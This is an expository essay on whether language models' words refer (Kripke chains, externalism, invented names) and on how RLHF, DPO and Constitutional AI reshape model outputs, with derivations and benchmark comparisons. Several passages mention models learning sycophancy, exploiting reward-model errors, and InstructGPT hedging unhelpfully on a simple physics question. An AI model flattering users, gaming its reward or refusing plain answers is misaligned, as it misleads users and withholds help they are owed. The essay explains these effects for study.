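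This seems right as an answer to the charge that the match is trivial, and the experiments support it. If any correspondence would do, Abdou and colleagues' shuffled colours would have fitted as well as the real ones. But accepting this answer means giving up the idea that structure alone determines what the model's representations correspond to. Using the cosine restricts only the model's side of the comparison, and people still decide that kilometres count as a relation between cities and spoon-distance doesn't. There may also be more than one nontrivial match.

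### Who uses the correspondence

The rings of a tree correspond to the years it has lived, but the tree doesn't use them to tell its age. The philosopher Nicholas Shea's 2018 account therefore requires more than a match. As Søgaard presents it, a structural correspondence is exploitable if the system is sensitive to a relation between its internal states, and if the matching relation in the world matters to the system. To give the states content, the correspondence must also directly explain why the system performs well.

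Søgaard thinks language models pass. They compute with relations between vectors, and sometimes answer analogy questions by something close to adding and subtracting vectors. Models whose vector spaces are more similar to those of other languages, or to databases of facts, also do better on various tasks.

Changing the date neuron changed the answer, which supports the part about sensitivity. The link between similarity and performance is weaker evidence, because better training could improve both without one explaining the other.

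It is also unclear how the world matters to a system trained only to predict text. Suppose every writer in a corpus puts a town 100 km too far north. A model that copies the mistake will have a lower loss than one that puts the town in the right place. The model succeeds most directly because it matches what people write, and matching the world helps only to the extent that people write accurately.

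This doesn't rule out reference, but it makes it hard to say that the correspondence with the world *directly* explains the model's success. Frances Egan doubts Shea's account more generally. She argues that which explanations count as direct seems to depend on which ones we find simplest, and she doesn't see how our taste in explanations could determine what a state represents. She would require the correspondence to be part of the system's proper function, meaning what the system is for. A language model's function might just be to predict text, although Søgaard argues that the vector structure serves that function too.

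Søgaard distinguishes strong reference, to the world itself, from weak reference, to some representation of it such as images or brain activity. He claims empirical support only for the weak kind.

### A road with two readings

The relations a text describes between places can narrow down which places its names refer to. Suppose three towns lie on a straight road that runs from west to east, with 10 km between each town and the next. The octopus has read that Aldby and Borby are 10 km apart, Borby and Corby are 10 km apart, and Aldby and Corby are 20 km apart. This leaves two ways to match the names to the towns, because Borby must be in the middle but Aldby could be at either end.

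| Name | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Aldby | Western town | Eastern town |
| Borby | Middle town | Middle town |
| Corby | Eastern town | Western town |

The octopus could work out from the distances alone that "Borby" must be the middle town, but not which of the end towns is Aldby.

Adding *Aldby is west of Borby* doesn't help, because the second reading still works if "west" stands for east. Adding that the sun sets in the west doesn't help either, because "sets" can then stand for rises. Each new sentence brings new words, which the octopus can interpret only through other words.

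An irregularity does help. Suppose the western town has 900 inhabitants and the eastern one 40, and the octopus reads that Aldby has 900. The second reading now fails, and swapping number words won't easily rescue it, because the counting numbers have a smallest member and no largest, so they can't be flipped like the road. The world is full of such irregularities, and text describes many of them, so Piantadosi and Hill's strong claim is more plausible for a whole language than for a few sentences. Once the right road has been identified, a rich enough description may well leave only one way to match the names to the towns.

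But the description alone doesn't identify the road. If another valley has three towns with the same spacing and populations, the description fits it equally well, and a description of Middle-earth fits no real place at all. A single link to the actual road, such as a signpost at the edge of Aldby, would settle both which valley the text is about and which end of the road is which. In Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment, the people who fitted the probe supplied such links by using real coordinates. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2021 study by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick in which language models needed only a few grounded examples to line up their concepts with the real ones.

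Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière therefore deny that relations between words are enough for reference. As Rhee (2026) reports in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, they also require that a model's internal states carry information about the world through some causal route, and that the model's history of selection gave those states the function of carrying it. The causal route doesn't have to run through eyes or hands. A was looking at a coconut when she wrote the message, so the octopus has a causal route to coconuts without ever seeing one.

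## Reference inherited from human speakers

The octopus is causally connected to coconuts through another speaker. Philosophers who accept semantic externalism think this kind of connection can be enough for reference, because they hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind, such as where the speaker got the word. If so, a model's words might refer because its training text came from people whose words already referred, regardless of how accurately the model's internal states represent the world.

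### Peano, beeches and water

On an older view, associated with Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a name refers to whatever fits the information that speakers connect with it. Saul Kripke argued against this with cases of people who know almost nothing about someone but can still talk about them. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) gives a case of this kind. Luke has read a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke texts a friend that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, he says something false about Peano. If the older view were right, "Peano" in his message would refer to Gödel, the only person who fits Luke's information, and the message would be true.

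Kripke's alternative is that a name's reference passes from speaker to speaker along a chain. Parents name a baby, friends pick up the name and pass it on, and eventually a stranger who overhears it can use it to refer to that person without knowing who they are. *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (Koch, 2025) separates two steps. First, someone fixes the reference, either by pointing at the bearer or by stipulating that the name belongs to whoever fits a description. Other speakers then join the chain by hearing the name from someone already in it and intending to use it as that person did.

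Hilary Putnam made a similar case for words that stand for kinds of thing. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says *This is a beech*, the sentence is false, so "beech" refers to beeches even when that speaker uses it. Putnam explained this partly by the word's history and partly by ordinary speakers' deference to experts. He also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water" but been talking about different liquids.

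### Text with a history

A common argument against reference in language models is that their input is only strings of symbols, and strings don't determine what they stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings in a corpus have histories. Like a language model, Luke can't inspect the history of "Peano", and he is wrong about where it leads, but it still determines whom he is talking about. If ants happen to trace the same sentence in sand, they have said nothing about anyone, because no such history connects their tracks to Peano.

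The question is then whether a model belongs, as Luke does, to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that it does. Their claim is only about a model's words, and they leave open whether the model itself refers to things, as a speaker does.

The last example is Izzy, who has been in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and communicates only through a screen of text. He learns to send messages like "Get me out of here!" and to write about Peano. Most people would presumably say that he refers to Peano, which suggests that reference doesn't require seeing or touching anything. The example is weaker evidence that language models refer, because Izzy is a person who wants to get out, and that may be why we count him as a speaker.

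Whether a model's words refer to anything affects how we can criticise its output. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, point out that if "Peano" refers to nobody in a machine-written biography of Peano, we can't call the biography's mistaken statements false. We could only judge readers' interpretations of it.

### Intending to use a name as others do

In Kripke's chains, each new speaker has to intend to use the name as the previous one did. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to your pet aardvark, you got the name from other speakers, but you aren't using it to refer to the emperor. A model without intentions apparently can't meet this condition.

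Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the condition for inheriting reference can't be very demanding, because small children refer to things without thinking about reference or language communities. At most, it requires an implicit intention to use the word as others do. They leave open whether a model can have such an intention.

Koch assumes that models have no mental states and tries to show that their words refer anyway. He distinguishes several readings of Kripke's condition. It might require the speaker to intend to refer to a particular person, or only to whoever other speakers refer to. The weakest reading requires only that the speaker not intend to use the name differently. A model without intentions meets that condition, but so does a parrot, so something still has to keep later uses in line with earlier ones. Koch thinks that people's intentions usually do this, and that a model's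 design does it instead, because developers build language models to apply words as the training text does.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* quotes and rejects this claim. According to the essay, training treats text purely as data about which words follow which, much as someone might count the "and"s in philosophy books while ignoring their meaning. It concludes that ChatGPT's names aren't links in Kripke's chains but can still refer, because its designers intended it to give true answers. A thermostat has no intentions either, yet the temperature it displays is true or false because someone built it to report temperatures.

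The essay supports its account of training partly with ChatGPT's own explanations, which are weak evidence because, in the appendix, ChatGPT attributes them to public documentation. The counting argument also seems to prove too much. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) points out that a photocopied page about Shakespeare is still about Shakespeare, whichever features of the ink the photocopier responds to.

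Designers' intentions are also an awkward basis for reference in base models. Lederman and Mahowald imagine one team building a model to measure sentence probabilities and another building the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second produced meaningful text. A base model closely resembles the first team's model, and "designed to give true answers" describes it poorly.

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) adapts Gareth Evans's work to try to explain reference without appealing to intentions. Evans held that a community associates a body of information with each name. Producers deal with the name's bearer directly and can add to this information, while consumers only draw on it. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". On Grindrod's view, a language model is a consumer of every name it uses, because it has absorbed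 the associated information from text.

Evans still required an intention, mainly to determine which bearer of a shared name a speaker means. Grindrod suggests that the surrounding text might determine this instead. For example, if a model writes that Napoleon has eaten his ants and gone back to his burrow, its use of the name is presumably not part of the chain that leads back to the emperor.

### Which words have chains

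Externalists usually discuss names and words for natural kinds, such as "water". Baggio and Murphy argue that the account fits few other words. They doubt that "democracy" or "love" traces back to any object or event in the world. Words like "here", "now" and "us" depend on who is speaking and where, and a model isn't anywhere in the relevant sense. So a model's sentence *Peano taught in Turin* could be about Peano, although its sentence *I taught here* is about nobody. Koch, by contrast, thinks the account covers a wide class of words for kinds as well as names.

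They also object that models process tokens, which, unlike words, need not have a history. For example, one OpenAI tokeniser splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness". This objection seems less serious. A printer produces dots, but the words it prints can still refer, and what matters for a model is whether the whole word in its output depends in the right way on whole words that people wrote.

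Their deeper disagreement is with externalism itself. They hold that people use their intentions and mental models of the world to refer to things, and that words never refer on their own. On this view, the strings in a corpus have no reference for a language model to inherit. But they still want to be able to check a machine-written summary of research on electrons, so they suggest that the summary can be *about* electrons without referring to them. This preserves much of what Mandelkern and Linzen wanted, since a text about electrons can be wrong about electrons.

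### Would an n-gram model refer?

An n-gram model, a much older kind of language model, predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words, based on word frequencies in its training text. The simplest version ignores context and picks words at random. If a word's history of human use is all that matters for reference, even the words this version picks should refer, which may seem too generous.

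Lederman and Mahowald accept that words can refer even when a model picks them at random from a corpus. The model is in effect copying words that people wrote, so when it outputs "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, as it would in a photocopy. But they deny that the model's sentences mean anything. If it produces *Shakespeare was born in 1564*, that is a fluke, because nothing in the process connects the words with one another.

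Lederman and Mahowald think that for a new sentence to have meaning, the model must also be sensitive to some feature of the sentences it learned from. They propose intelligibility, meaning that someone could understand the string by the conventions of the language. A grammatical sentence can be unintelligible, as *You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail* shows. An intelligible sentence can also be false, such as *Shakespeare was born in 2023*. As a rough test, a model should produce intelligible text if it trained on intelligible text, and gibberish if it trained on gibberish. Modern language models seem to pass. A model that looks back only one or two words probably fails for longer sentences, though Lederman and Mahowald call this a borderline case.

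It is therefore easier for a network to produce a word that refers to something than a sentence that does. The word "Shakespeare" takes its reference from the corpus, and would keep it in a photocopy, which requires no learning. To write intelligibly about Shakespeare, a network needs a good deal of grammar and some grasp of which words make sense together, and next-token prediction can teach it both.

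Baggio and Murphy ask about a model trained only on ant trails that accidentally spell out English sentences. Suppose the ants happened to reproduce Wikipedia word for word. Training on either text could produce the same network. An externalist should say that "Peano" refers in the output of the network trained on Wikipedia but not in the output of the one trained on ant trails, even though no test could distinguish the two networks. This position is consistent, since Twin Earth works the same way. But it means that prediction doesn't *teach* a model this kind of reference, because the network's parameters are the same with or without it.

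### Names that no human has used

Lederman and Mahowald use their account of copied reference to defend what they call bibliotechnism, the view that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries or printing presses, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. They then raise a problem for this view. A model can apparently invent a name and use it to refer to someone, but a new name has no chain of earlier human uses from which the model could copy its reference.

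Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person and state facts about them without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet for the rights of the third estate, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take this to be Robespierre. They also proposed a harder task, in which a model would draw a new picture out of keyboard characters and name its parts. They expected models to succeed but left a proper test to others.

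People's intentions might still supply the reference at some other point, and they consider four:

- Human feedback during training. They reply that models without it also produce what seems to be meaningful text, and conjecture that such models could do the naming task well enough too.
- The developers' intentions. This leads back to the two teams with the same model.
- The user's intention in writing the prompt. But a program could generate the same prompt by chance, and they think the name would still refer.
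- The reader's understanding. They find this the most promising, but a reader can understand words that the wind has written in the sand equally well, and those words mean nothing.

Their suggestion that GPT-4 has intentions depends on interpretationism. Interpretationists in the philosophy of mind, such as Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing so explains its behaviour well. Supposing that GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" as a name for Robespierre explains what it wrote and predicts how it would answer further questions about her. For an interpretationist, that is direct evidence that the model has intentions, and having them doesn't require it to be conscious or especially intelligent. Someone who rejects interpretationism can resist the conclusion, and a defender of bibliotechnism can also deny that the new name refers.

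A less dramatic explanation may be that the name's reference is fixed by description. Kripke allowed speakers to do this, and Koch finds it plausible that a model could too. The description of Starlight consists of old words, like "Committee of Public Safety", which can inherit their reference as usual. However, the pamphlet in the description sounds more like the famous one by the Abbé Sieyès, who survived the Revolution. The chain behind an old name determines whom a muddled description is about, but a new name has no chain, so only the best overall fit or somebody's intention can determine this. It isn't clear that best fit is enough if nobody has stipulated that it should count.

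GPT-4 had also been through post-training, and Lederman and Mahowald didn't verify that the name was absent from its training text. For the example to count as evidence about prediction alone, researchers would need to repeat it with a base model whose training text they can search.

### One history, different networks

Søgaard objects that two models trained on the same text from different random starting parameters can differ in competence. Their words have the same history, so that history can't explain the difference.

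Such differences do occur, at least in grammar. Of the small transformers trained on English questions from different random starts, only some followed the hierarchical rule every time. Similarly, one network could reliably keep the names Peano and Gödel apart while another mixes them up.

An externalist can reply that Luke and Peano's biographer also differ enormously in what they know about Peano, yet both refer to him. The theory was never meant to explain how well speakers use a name. I think the externalist can therefore still claim that both networks' words refer, but has to concede Søgaard's point about competence, because we can't tell from a shared history what either network has learned.

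### Referring without being able to tell

A speaker who calls an elm a beech has inherited a word that refers to beeches without inheriting the ability to recognise them. Marconi's referential competence consists of such abilities, and a chain of uses doesn't pass them on. People who can't recognise beeches depend on others who can. A text-only model depends on people in this way for every word that applies to something outside the text.

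The chain also doesn't make sentences true. Luke's message is false, but the chain makes it meaningful. Similarly, a model that repeats a common mistake about Peano is still writing about Peano.

In 2026, Rhee proposed describing reference in terms of referential profiles, which include the ways speakers can describe a thing, recognise it again, tell it apart from others, draw inferences about it and correct mistakes. For "Paris", that includes knowing that it is the capital of France and not confusing it with Paris, Texas. No speaker uses the whole profile at once, and two people can discuss Paris successfully with quite different memories and images of it. Rhee therefore compares kinds of profile instead of asking whether a speaker has reference or lacks it. People build their profiles partly from perception and memory, while any profile a language model has must come from the traces that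 human profiles leave in text.

Profiles are useful because researchers can test them one part at a time. The reversal curse, for example, leaves gaps in a model's profiles of people. But profiles don't seem to be what makes a word refer, since Luke refers to Peano despite having almost no profile of him. Rhee keeps the externalist chain and adds profiles to explain how a speaker or a model can use the reference it has inherited. A text-only model might have a much fuller verbal profile of beeches than most English speakers, covering their timber, diseases and Latin name, and still be unable to pick one out in a wood.

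## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

If many writers credit Peano with Gödel's proof, a good next-token predictor will do the same, about as often as they do. Developers usually don't want this. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of people believe, which a model should be able to recognize but shouldn't assert in half of its answers on the subject. RLHF is meant to train the model to give the answers developers want. Most people use the term for the procedure that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used at OpenAI to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

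### From comparisons to a score

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers. The researchers tuned GPT-3 on answers to about 13,000 prompts, still using next-token prediction. The contractors then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Choosing the better of two answers is often easier than writing a good one, and ranking nine answers gives 36 such comparisons.

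A ranking contains no numbers, so the researchers needed a way to turn preferences into scores. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

How often people choose one answer over another depends only on the gap between the answers' scores. If the gap is 0, they choose each answer half the time. If it is 1, they choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and if it is 2, they choose it 88% of the time.

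The reward model, in this case a network with 6 billion parameters, learns to produce these scores. Its training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the scores give to the rater's choice. Next-token prediction uses the same kind of penalty, so the reward model also predicts people's behavior, but it predicts their choices between answers instead of their next word. It matched the contractors' choices 72.4% of the time, and 69.6% of the time for contractors whose choices were not in its training data. That is about as well as one could hope for it to do, since Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

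### The objective and its solution

In the last stage, the language model answers a prompt and the reward model scores the answer, so no person has to read it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. InstructGPT went through 256,000 rounds of this process, on about 31,000 prompts.

Maximising the score alone would be a bad idea. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain, the best model would then give only the top-scoring answer to each prompt, even if the scores captured people's preferences perfectly. They don't, so the model may also find strange answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

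$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, already trained on the example answers, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly $\pi$ is penalized for moving away from $\pi_0$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the same divergence as in the next-token loss.

The solution takes only a few lines of algebra. For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible answers:

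$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The right-hand side looks like a divergence, except that the quantities $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ don't add up to 1. Call their sum $Z$ and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The distribution $\pi^*$ gives each answer a probability proportional to its old one times $e^{r/\beta}$, with $Z$ as the normalizing constant. The objective then becomes $\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Training can't change $Z$, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when the model $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

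Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) states that the same solution holds when the reward comes from a program that checks answers. It also cautions that PPO and similar algorithms only approximate this objective.

### A true answer and a false one

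Suppose the starting model gives a fluent false answer a probability of 0.7 and a true one 0.3. When you compare two answers, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{true})}{\pi^*(\text{false})}=\frac{\pi_0(\text{true})}{\pi_0(\text{false})}\times e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$$

| What raters prefer | Gap in favour of the true answer | $\beta$ | New probability of the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer, 88% of the time | 2 | 1 | 0.76 |
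| The true answer, 88% of the time | 2 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| The false answer, 73% of the time | −1 | 1 | 0.14 |

With $\beta=1$, the new odds are the old odds times the raters' odds, here 3 to 7 times 88 to 12. If raters prefer the true answer 60% of the time, its probability rises only to 0.39. It overtakes the false answer only when raters prefer it more than 70% of the time.

A smaller $\beta$ gives the raters' preferences more weight. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02. With that value, a 51% preference changes the exact solution as much as an 88% preference does at $\beta=1$, and an 88% preference multiplies the odds of the preferred response by about $10^{43}$. A real training run may end far from the exact solution. Ouyang and colleagues also kept training InstructGPT on next-token prediction with GPT-3's training text during this stage, to limit the damage to its other abilities.

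Some developers repeatedly replace the starting model in the penalty with the newly trained one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that $k$ such rounds have the same solution as one round with $\beta$ divided by $k$. In the example, two rounds at $\beta=1$ would bring the probability of the true answer to 0.96.

### How this differs from prediction

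In RLHF, the model writes the whole answer itself instead of continuing real text, so it trains on the contexts its own mistakes create, which pretraining mostly leaves out. The score usually comes only at the end, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, while the penalty for moving away from the original model is spread over the tokens. A single score for several hundred tokens gives little indication of which tokens were wrong.

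RLHF can also make a wrong answer less likely. In pretraining, the model becomes more likely to produce the sentences in its corpus, whether they are true or false. In RLHF, a comparison makes the losing answer less likely relative to the winner. But it shows only that the rater preferred another answer, not that the losing answer is false. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best model, so no particular score separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. If both answers are false, training still favours the one the rater prefers.

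The biggest difference is that after RLHF an answer's probability depends on what raters prefer. It no longer estimates how often people write something, and it may be less well calibrated as a measure of confidence. RLHF makes answers more truthful only if raters recognise the truth and care about it. If they share the misconception, the last row of the table applies, and if they like answers that agree with them, the model can learn sycophancy.

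OpenAI told the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness, but reversed this order for the final evaluations. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told the contractors to reward humility about what one knows. They also say that the model follows the preferences of a particular group, shaped by the researchers' instructions and by which customers sent prompts, rather than "human values" in general.

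A single score also doesn't show why raters disagree. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes human feedback as noisy, subjective and variable from rater to rater. If raters prefer an answer 88% of the time, each of them may make a mistake in 12% of cases, or 12% of them may consistently hold the opposite view. The Bradley–Terry score gap is 2 in both cases.

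### Answers the starting model never gives

If the starting model gives an answer $y$ zero probability ($\pi_0(y)=0$), then $\pi^*(y)=0$ too, however large the reward, because zero times any $e^{r/\beta}$ is zero.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash* that a standard language model never gives a finite answer a probability of exactly zero, because its final step gives every token some probability. The practical obstacle is sampling. An answer with a probability of one in a billion has about a one in 4,000 chance of turning up in 256,000 attempts. The exact solution to the training objective might make that answer very probable, but training would almost certainly never sample it. Such an answer can still become more likely indirectly, when rewards for other answers change parameters that they share. InstructGPT, for example, sometimes followed instructions in other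 languages although more than 96% of its tuning data was in English, but it often still answered in English.

Wu and colleagues measured how training with rewards from automatic checkers changes which problems a model can solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised a small model's success on the first attempt from 12% to 96%. But with 2,048 attempts at each problem, the model solved all of them both before and after training. Over a wider set of 3,404 questions, a later version of the trained model solved 48 that the starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. After training, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model solved 83 maths questions that it hadn't solved before, and failed on 104 that it had.

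These experiments didn't use human feedback, and the small model had already learned from a reasoning model's output before they began. They are still a reasonable guide to RLHF because the objective is the same. *SAGE* (2026) offers a theorem that standard methods can't introduce correct answers that the starting model practically never produces. It argues that a method that guides the sampling can. On this evidence, RLHF mostly selects among answers that a model has already learned to produce through prediction, including prediction of the contractors' examples.

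### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which does without a separate reward model, comes from solving the reweighting formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z$ is the hard part, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But Bradley–Terry needs only the gap between two rewards, and $Z$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, this leaves a loss that contains only the language model's own probabilities:

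$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

You can check this against the first row of the table. The probability of the true answer rose from 0.3 to 0.76, and that of the false one fell from 0.7 to 0.24. The natural logarithms of the ratios 0.76/0.3 and 0.24/0.7 differ by 2, the original gap.

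With DPO, the model can learn from a fixed set of answer pairs, without generating new answers during training. The pairs can contain answers from another source, so DPO can make the model more likely to give an answer that it would hardly ever have generated itself. According to *CAMEL* (2026), developers moved towards methods like DPO because reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation and is sensitive to its settings. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, Rafailov and colleagues report that GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. The models being compared had at most 6 billion parameters.

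However, the loss depends only on the gap, so training can lower the loss by making both answers less likely. If the true answer falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and the false one from 0.7 to 0.06, the gap is still about 2, but the remaining probability has gone to answers nobody compared. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the two methods are equivalent only under an assumption that is usually unstated.

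### AI judges and written principles

Developers have also replaced some of the human raters with language models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists this and the move from PPO to direct methods among the main ways RLHF has changed. In an early example, *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues wanted to train Anthropic's assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. They wrote a "constitution" of roughly ten principles and used it in two stages.

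"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes a two-stage training method. In the first stage, the researchers took a model that human feedback had already made helpful and gave it prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. If it explained how to break into a neighbour's wifi, for example, they asked it to criticise its answer using one of a set of written principles and then rewrite it. After several rounds of this, they tuned a pretrained model on the final versions. In the second stage, the tuned model produced pairs of answers, and a language model chose the better one according to a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on human comparisons for helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning as in ordinary RLHF. Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels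 for harm.

The reweighting formula is the same as before, since only the source of $r$ has changed. A short list of principles is far easier to inspect than tens of thousands of private comparisons. But the effect of a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" depends on how the judge interprets it, and the judge learned what counts as harmful from its own pretraining and earlier feedback. If the judge mistakes the false answer for the true one, the true answer's probability falls to 0.14, as it would with a mistaken human rater.

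## What human feedback changes in measured competence

If RLHF mostly selects among answers a base model can already produce, it should improve a model's answers to questions about grammar more than the model's grammar itself. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of three large open models on new English minimal pairs, many with rare words. The first test was the usual one, which compares the probabilities of the two sentences. In the second, a prompt asked whether a sentence was grammatically acceptable, and the model was right if it leaned more towards "Yes" for the grammatical sentence than for the ungrammatical one. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model got right.

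| Model | Probability, base | Probability, tuned | Question, base | Question, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 77.4 | 58.9 | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.3 | 76.4 | 82.7 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.6 | 75.2 | 85.9 | 87.2 |

All three tuned models did better on the question, but only by 1 to 7 points, because the base models were already good at it. Human feedback may not account for the whole gain, since the tuned versions had also gone through the rest of their developers' post-training. White and Arase write that tuning consistently lowers the probability score, although Llama's rose slightly. Gemma's fell by 18.5 points, but its tuned version beat every other model on the question, so the drop doesn't reflect a loss of grammatical ability. More likely, tuning on conversations changes how probable a bare sentence is for reasons unrelated to grammar.

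Studies of models' internals also suggest that models acquire most of their linguistic competence in pretraining. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compares the circuits that handle subject-verb agreement in different languages, in five pairs of small base and tuned models. Tuning had no consistent effect on how similar the circuits were across languages. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that base versions of Qwen3 were slightly better than tuned ones at choosing between "a" and "an", which requires some idea of the word that follows. The tuned versions were better at choosing between "is" and "are" when the choice depended on arithmetic, a focus of their post-training.

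Human feedback can also damage other language skills. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), a model's translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse during RLHF while its reward went up.

### Entailment and facts

Base and tuned models are hard to compare fairly on entailment. A base model usually needs a few worked examples in the prompt, while a tuned model may have been trained on thousands of similar problems. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) points out that tuning on one set of entailment problems is likely to help with others, so a higher score may come from training on the task. In entity tracking, for example, tuning helped OLMo 2 answer direct questions but not choose the right continuation.

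Results on factual knowledge depend on the test. On the Polish exam questions in *LLMzSzŁ* (2025), tuning raised the scores of eight open models by 0.3 to 3.5 points and lowered the score of a ninth by 1.8. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that tuned models did at least as well overall as their base versions on questions about real-world statistics. But in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026), the base version of Gemma 3 27B, which completed text, scored 0.116 higher than the tuned version, which answered through its chat interface. The base version scored higher on every type of fact tested. The tuned model may still have stored those facts, since the question format differed too.

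Truthfulness is different from knowledge, because a model may have learned both a fact and a popular misconception about it. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to separate the shallow effects of tuning from the deeper ones by adding only the shallow changes to a base model. These changes made the model safer and less toxic, but didn't close the gap with the tuned model on school maths or on TruthfulQA, a test built around questions that people often answer wrongly. So tuning seems to change which answers a model gives as well as their tone.

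### How many words change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, counted the word choices that tuning changes. They had Llama 2 Chat 7B answer 1,000 prompts, always using its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Many of the other tokens were stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and the beginnings of apologies. Two other pairs of models gave similar results, although their tuned versions had only supervised tuning.

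This is good evidence that most of the knowledge in the answers came from pretraining, but it makes the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model always had the chat model's answer so far to guide it. Once an answer begins *Thank you for asking! The*, even a base model will probably go on to answer the question, whereas on its own it might have written more questions. A few tokens can also matter a lot, since a single "not" can reverse an answer, and 7.8% of a 200-token answer is about 16 tokens.

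Lin and colleagues also put three carefully written examples and some general instructions in the base model's prompt. With strong base models, this matched or beat some tuned versions, so prompting alone can provide a good part of what tuning adds.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) reported even sparser changes after reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. Next-token probabilities barely changed at more than 80% of positions, and in some cases more than 98%, though the trained models performed much better. Supervised tuning changed far more positions.

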